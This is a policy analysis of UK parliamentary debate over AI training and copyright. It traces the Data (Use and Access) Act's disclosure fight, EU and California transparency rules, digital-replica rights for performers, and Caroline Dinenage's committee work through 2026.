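Polly Billington, a Labour MP, suggested a way round the timetable. The Digital Economy Act 2010 had given ministers a power to act later if music piracy got bad enough, and she thought the Data Bill could do the same for AI. Bryant disliked the idea because MPs cannot amend regulations, only accept or reject them. A week later, having read the 2010 debates, he said the next government had never implemented most of that Act.

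### 10 June and the final Act

On 4 June the government offered peers shorter deadlines and a wider report, as Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025) shows, but they insisted on 49F. This was risky because a bill dies if both Houses insist on their positions without offering an alternative. Kidron promised to accept whatever the Commons did next.

When Bryant brought the government's offer to the Commons on 10 June, he warned that the EU needed to see settled law before renewing its judgement that British data protection law was adequate. That judgement, which was due for renewal, lets personal data flow freely from the EU to Britain. This was a good reason to finish the Bill quickly, but it was not an argument against disclosure. Ministers could have finished the Bill just as quickly by accepting 49F.

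Dinenage welcomed the new amendments but said they missed the point, because creators would still have no practical redress when developers used their work without permission or payment. She said the government was giving itself nine months instead of twelve "to conclude what we already know", and called the offer "a thinly veiled attempt to kick the can down the road". She also accused ministers of "gaslighting" MPs, and Complete Music Update used the accusation in its headline, *Don’t gaslight MPs warns Caroline Dinenage* (2025).

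Bryant pointed out that Dinenage's own committee had asked for some of these measures and that the Conservatives had tabled almost identical ones. The joint letter in February and new clause 20 confirm this.

On 11 June Lord Berkeley of Knighton proposed a last version, which would have required developers to publish a list of the copyright works they had used, except those they had licensed. According to Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*, supporters argued that this would push developers to buy licences to avoid publicity, and that owners could enforce it themselves at no public cost. The proposal answered the financial objection, but it came too late. The Lords passed the Bill without it, and the Bill became law on 19 June.

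On AI and copyright, the Data Act requires three documents from ministers and nothing from developers:

- an economic impact assessment of the four consultation options, within nine months, covering owners and developers and including individuals and small firms;
- a report, also within nine months, with proposals on technical measures, access to data, transparency, licensing and enforcement, including for AI systems developed abroad;
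- a statement to Parliament within six months on progress with the other two.

Ministers published their report on 18 March 2026, the last day the Act allowed. It put off any decision on changing the law, so Dinenage's complaint about delay looks fair, though ministers did at least drop the opt-out exception as their preferred option.

### The parliamentary working group

Kyle's expert groups were for people from the creative and technology industries. To placate Parliament, the government proposed a separate group of MPs and peers. It told the two select committee chairs late on Friday 6 June, in an email to an unmonitored inbox, and wrote to all MPs the next morning. Meg Hillier, the Labour MP who chairs the Liaison Committee, which is made up of select committee chairs, objected that scrutinising policy and making it were different jobs. Bryant apologised for the email and said the group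 would be an "informal sounding board".

Dinenage said her committee would take part in the group but called it a "distraction technique". She feared it would be "simply a channel" through which ministers reported on their own talks with industry.

Kyle's reply to the three chairs, on 19 June, did little to reassure Dinenage. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025) records an apology for failing to consult them "in our haste to reassure MPs and peers". His department would manage the group, and Parliament would neither run nor fund it. Its purpose was "to act as a channel" for interested members to stay in touch with ministers. Kyle meant a two-way channel, but Dinenage had used the same word as a criticism. The Data Act did not mention the group, so ministers had no legal duty to convene it or listen to it.

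### Can developers disclose what they trained on?

Bryant's main practical objection was that a developer could obey a disclosure law without telling copyright owners anything useful. In April he saw no point in "somebody dumping a list of millions or billions of URLs", as Parallel Parliament records, and in May he said such a list would be "neither effective nor proportionate". He added that the EU was struggling with the same problem.

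The list's length is a smaller obstacle than he implied, because a newspaper could search a billion web addresses for its own in moments. The harder problem is that an address does not show whose work is on the page. A photographer whose picture appears on a client's site would not find it by searching for her own address, and the developer may not know the picture is hers. 49B required "an effective mechanism" for owners to identify all their works, which assumes that developers can match files to owners. In Privacy Laws & Business' *Lords amend DUAB to require transparency in relation to AI models*, Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, objected to this demand for "all individual works". She later told TechRepublic that such sweeping duties risked "unintended consequences" for AI in Britain.

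The EU settled for much less. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's template, developers name the large public datasets they used and list the websites they scraped most heavily, roughly the top tenth by volume, with a lower requirement for small firms. A large publisher can use the summary to learn that a developer scraped its site, but most small sites will not appear, and novelists cannot check whether their books were in the data. The Commission could not fine anyone for breaking the rule until August 2026, and models already on the market when it began have until August 2027 to comply, so there is little experience of enforcement.

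California was a poor example for Dinenage to choose in May 2025. Its disclosure law did not take effect until January 2026, so the developers who had stayed in Silicon Valley were not yet subject to it. The law requires a high-level summary of the datasets behind a model, including where they came from, whether they contain copyright material and whether the developer bought or licensed them. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block even this, arguing that it would expose trade secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic are still based in San Francisco, so her prediction that developers would stay has held up, but a general summary is much less demanding than new clause 4 would have been.

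Bryant was therefore right that nobody had a working system for disclosing each work used in training. But his objection does not apply to new clause 3, because a company knows which crawlers it runs and why, and it could publish that without identifying any book or photograph.

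## Film, music, likeness and news: what her committee asked for and what ministers promised

If AI developers disclosed which works they copied, novelists would benefit more than actors. A novelist usually owns her book, but a studio usually owns the film an actor appears in, and disclosure would not stop anyone from imitating the actor's voice. Under Dinenage, the committee has pursued these problems in two reports and a series of letters to ministers, but most of its requests are still outstanding.

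### Film and television

The Culture, Media and Sport Committee began an inquiry into British film and high-end television in July 2023, paused it for the 2024 election and resumed it that autumn. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in the committee's report of 10 April 2025, begins with the technology's benefits. Martin Adams of the effects company Metaphysic told MPs that Robert Zemeckis had made *Here* (2024) in Britain because of the country's facilities and technical reputation. The film used AI to change its actors' ages. Producers wanted to use such tools but also wanted guidance. One of them, Jane Featherstone, had "not heard anyone talk about training for AI" in discussions of skills.

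Other witnesses feared for jobs and pay. The Writers' Guild of Great Britain feared that producers would hire writers to polish AI drafts and pay them less than for an original script. In a survey by Equity, the performers' union, 65% of performers saw AI as a threat to employment, rising to 93% among audio artists. Equity published those figures in April 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and they do not show how many jobs had been lost.

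The committee made three main recommendations on AI in the industry:

- Ministers should abandon the opt-out exception and require developers to license any copyright work before training on it.
- They should fund an AI "observatory" and a technology demonstration hub at the British Film Institute.
- They should set up a certification scheme for ethical AI use, compulsory for UK broadcasters and for productions that receive tax incentives or National Lottery money.

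Certification is the most original of these proposals. UK copyright law does not cover training in California, but ministers can refuse to subsidise a film that uses the resulting model. Witnesses defined ethical use partly as using tools trained on licensed data, so a certifier would still have to find out what data a tool's developer had used.

The licensing recommendation is less clear. Dinenage says the law already requires a licence, so the committee may have wanted a new rule or wanted ministers to enforce the existing one. Ed Newton-Rex, who runs the certification body Fairly Trained, told MPs that developers train on unlicensed creative work if they want to replace the creative industries, "not if you want to cure cancer". That distinction is too simple, because scientists use general-purpose models trained partly on books and articles.

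The government replied on 3 July 2025. The law firm Reed Smith found in *UK government responds to report on British film and high-end TV* that the reply mostly dismissed or deferred the committee's proposals. Screen Daily reported that the industry still had no clear guidance on AI and copyright. Dinenage told the Commons the same day that ministers had "rejected or ignored a raft of proposals" to protect artists' intellectual property and moral rights, and suggested that Bryant might be "the Government's very own Dr No" (Hansard, 2025). She did welcome extra money for the UK Global Screen Fund, which the committee had recommended.

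Ministers have since dropped their preference for the opt-out exception. Replying to the Lords committee in May 2026, they also confirmed that developers need licences under current law, according to SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* (2026). They did not commit to any new statutory measures.

Even compulsory licensing might do little for actors. BECS's *The government published its long awaited report on copyright and AI yesterday* points out that performers do not usually control how others use the films they appear in. A studio could license its whole catalogue to an AI developer and keep the fee. BECS, which collects payments for performers, wants them to decide whether developers may use their work and to be paid for any use.

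### Authors and musicians

The committee's April 2024 report on creator remuneration was about low and unpredictable pay, of which AI was only one cause. Dinenage spoke of a "perfect storm" of AI and changing audience habits, in a statement that Music Business Worldwide's *UK politicians call for changes in streaming royalty split* reprinted. She had been the minister for part of the almost three years between the committee's streaming report and this one. The Council of Music Makers, which represents performers, songwriters and producers, welcomed the new report but complained that nobody had dealt with musicians' pay in that time.

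The best-known recommendation was a levy to pay for private copying, the copies people make of songs and other works on their own devices. Under the industry's proposal, the Smart Fund, manufacturers would pay a small percentage of the sales of devices that can store creative work, and the fund would share the money among creators and performers. Arts Professional reported in 2024 that 45 other countries had similar schemes. The committee also warned that British creators could lose payments from foreign schemes because Britain has no scheme that pays foreign creators in return.

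The levy would pay for an older kind of copying that is too scattered to license one copy at a time. It would not pay anyone for AI training.

The government's reply in November 2024 did not commit to a fund, according to Wired-Gov's *Creator remuneration* (2024). In a September 2026 interview with the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS), Dinenage said that ministers had still not ruled one out (*Dame Caroline Dinenage MP*, 2026). They had told her that streaming might have reduced private copying and that they wanted more research. The possible fall in copying is a reasonable argument for a smaller levy, but it doesn't address the worry about foreign payments.

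The report's other main proposal was a Freelancers' Commissioner. Ministers offered a "freelance champion" instead, which Dinenage described in July 2025 as a long way from what the committee had repeatedly asked for. By September 2026 they had appointed the first Freelance Champions. She welcomed the appointments in the interview and said the committee had called for a champion in the last Parliament, which makes the result look closer to the request than it was.

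### Why copyright does not protect a voice or a face

A digital replica is an AI-made imitation of a real person's voice, face or performance. Copyright protects works such as scripts, songs and films, but an actor's voice isn't a work because nobody wrote or composed it. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 separately gives performers rights over their performances, but a replica speaking new lines is not a recording of anything the actor performed.

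John Enser, of the law firm CMS, said in Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026) that UK performers have "no direct protections" against replicas as such. He said copying old recordings to build a replica may still infringe copyright or performers' rights, but those rights might belong to a film studio instead of the actor.

Contracts make this worse. Equity told the committee that 79% of performers did not fully understand their rights before signing a contract for AI work. Companies had also used contracts that predate the technology to justify training AI on recorded performances. Mathilde Pavis, a legal consultant, argued that performers should transfer their rights only for a particular project, and never permanently.

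The committee took up much of this. According to SCL's *Select Committee report on British film and high-end television* (2025), the committee wanted ministers to stop companies from treating old contractual waivers as permission for AI use, review the law within six months and implement the Beijing Treaty, an international agreement on audiovisual performers' rights. Reed Smith (2025) described the aim as reforming the 1988 Act to deal with voice cloning and deepfakes. Preventing companies from relying on old waivers seems the most useful step for working actors. The treaty covers performances, so it would not by itself stop someone from imitating a face.

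Equity wants to go further, and on 30 November 2026 it sent Lisa Nandy an open letter calling for "personality rights" over a person's appearance, voice, mannerisms and movement. About 5,000 of its members had signed, including Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and Olivia Colman, according to The A.V. Club's *British stars unite to protest AI thievery of their likenesses* (2026). Under its proposal, everyone could object to an unauthorised replica, and professional performers would also have a property right they could license for agreed uses and periods.

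The right to object is easier to defend than the property right, though Parliament would have to allow satire and drama about real people. The property right could bring back the problem with contracts, because a studio that can demand an actor's recording rights can also demand a licence to her face. The limits on use and duration would therefore have to be compulsory.

Onwurah has proposed a different approach, through data protection. In *Personal Data (Digital Twin)* she set out a bill, planned for 9 September 2026, to ban making a "digital twin" of anyone without explicit consent. Her definition covers both deepfakes and the profiles that technology firms build to predict what people will do, so the bill is much broader than performers need. It was a Ten Minute Rule Bill, which backbenchers use mainly for publicity and which rarely becomes law.

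Ministers accept that the law is out of date. They promised a consultation on digital replicas for summer 2026 but had not opened it by mid-October. Inquisitr reported at the end of November that the culture department expected to open it by the end of the year. Nandy had told Labour's conference on 30 September that she would tackle abusive and non-consensual images. Equity (2026) welcomed this and asked again for personality rights, since an actor can lose work to a cloned voice in an advertisement even if the clone is not abusive in the sense Nandy meant.

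### News

In her speech of 7 May 2025, Dinenage complained that people often overlook news in the copyright debate. Newspapers, magazines and news websites license their articles, she said, and the income helps to pay for independent journalism, which democracy needs. According to Hansard, she argued that scraping undermines this licensing and diverts money from publishers. She also mentioned that the world's average press freedom score had fallen to a record low, though a global average is weak evidence about the finances of British newspapers.

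Her argument is sound but incomplete. A publisher cannot easily sell what a developer can get for free. But she gave no figure for the income at stake, and a licence fee goes to the publisher, which need not spend it on reporters. A national paper with a large archive is also more likely to get a deal than a local one.

Licensing for training would not bring back the readers publishers lose to AI search summaries. The separate crawlers proposed in new clause 3 might have helped, but Parliament did not adopt the clause. Ministers have not given news a separate strand in their later work on AI and copyright.

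### The four strands of March 2026

Nandy and Kendall wrote to Dinenage on 18 March 2026, the day they published the reports that the Data Act required. According to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from Rt Hon Lisa Nandy MP* (2026), they would not reform copyright until they were confident that the changes would serve both the economy and citizens. Meanwhile they announced four pieces of work:

- a summer consultation on digital replicas;
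- an autumn taskforce on labelling AI-generated content;
- a review of how creators can control their works online, including technical standards and best practice on training-data transparency;
- a working group for independent and smaller creative organisations.

Developers can ignore "best practice", so it fell well short of what Dinenage had voted for in 2025. In the September interview she said the reset felt like going "all the way back to the beginning", with the country no further forward than two years before. That was true of the law, but it understated the political change. In those two years ministers had proposed a copyright exception and then backed away from it, partly because of campaigns like hers.

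In the petition *Protect creators' rights*, Phelan asked for a statutory duty on developers to disclose the copyright works they train on. It passed the 10,000 signatures that oblige the government to respond. In its reply of 27 August 2026, the government accepted that transparency "can help right holders assert their rights". It said the review would consider a statutory duty among other proposals, but that any requirement had to be useful, workable and proportionate. Ministers had said much the same when they rejected Kidron's amendments, though they had now at least agreed to consider a duty.

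### Who is in charge?

The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade signed the petition reply. It did not yet exist under that name when Nandy and Kendall wrote to Dinenage in March. Andy Burnham broke up Kendall's technology department after becoming prime minister in July 2026, and within days the House of Lords was pressing the government to explain its plans for AI and science, as Saran (2026) reported in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*.

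Nandy's department regained "Digital" in its name, and the committee changed its own name to match, but responsibility for AI went elsewhere. Onwurah's letter of 4 September, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), addresses Kanishka Narayan as minister for AI in both the Cabinet Office and the business department. Bryant and his successor, Ian Murray, had each held posts in the culture and technology departments at the same time, which was useful because one minister heard from both sides. The change ended that arrangement, and Murray now works only in the culture department.

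Dinenage wrote to Murray on 13 October. Her letter, published by UK Parliament, asked six questions:

1. Where does ministerial responsibility for AI and copyright now sit?
2. What are the culture department's ministers and officials doing to get copyright and creators' interests into the government's AI strategy?
3. When will the consultation on digital replicas open?
4. How far have ministers got with the labelling taskforce, and do they still expect its interim report in autumn 2026?
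5. What are they doing to support collective licensing, including for smaller and independent creators?
6. When will they publish the review of creator control?

Half of these questions ask when ministers will do what they had already announced. The question about the taskforce came after SCL had reported in May that the government had already set it up. The first question should have been the easiest to answer. The business department's signature on the petition reply suggests that it leads on copyright, but does not formally make it responsible, and the chair of the relevant committee should not have to infer who is responsible from a signature.

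She asked for answers by 30 October. A web search and a news search found no reply from Murray, though he may have sent one.

### A legal duty or a meeting?

In May 2025 Dinenage had backed a legal duty to disclose, with a regulator to enforce it. The letter did not ask for such a law, and neither did she in her ALCS interview three weeks before it. When ALCS asked what transparency might look like in practice, she said the government had a role "in convening the tech sector and rightsholder groups" to discuss what measures there should be.

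This need not be a retreat, although it sounds like one. The interviewer had credited Dinenage with calling for "much tougher transparency requirements", and she did not correct this. She also complained that ministers had left the industry to work out licensing "in the absence of any regulation". Talks could settle what a legal duty should contain, which Bryant said nobody had worked out. Dinenage may have been describing the next step open to a government with no bill before Parliament.

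Dinenage's account of why the earlier working group failed is still a good reason to doubt that talks would be enough. Another round would need a deadline or a credible threat of legislation to give the participants a reason to agree.

She was more definite about collective licensing, in which one body grants permission for many rights holders at once and shares out the fees. She called organisations like ALCS "absolutely key" and said collective licensing was the best way to stop smaller creators from being swallowed up. ALCS has an obvious interest in that answer, but the case is good, because a developer will not negotiate with 100,000 authors separately and few of them could afford a lawyer if it did. The government prefers to leave licensing to the market, according to SCL, and is piloting an online marketplace called the Creative Content Exchange.

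Collective licensing works only if developers need the licence, and those that train abroad may not need a British one. The fees also have to reach the people whose work was used. Unless developers disclose their training data, a collecting society would have to estimate whose books were in it, and an author the society missed would get nothing.
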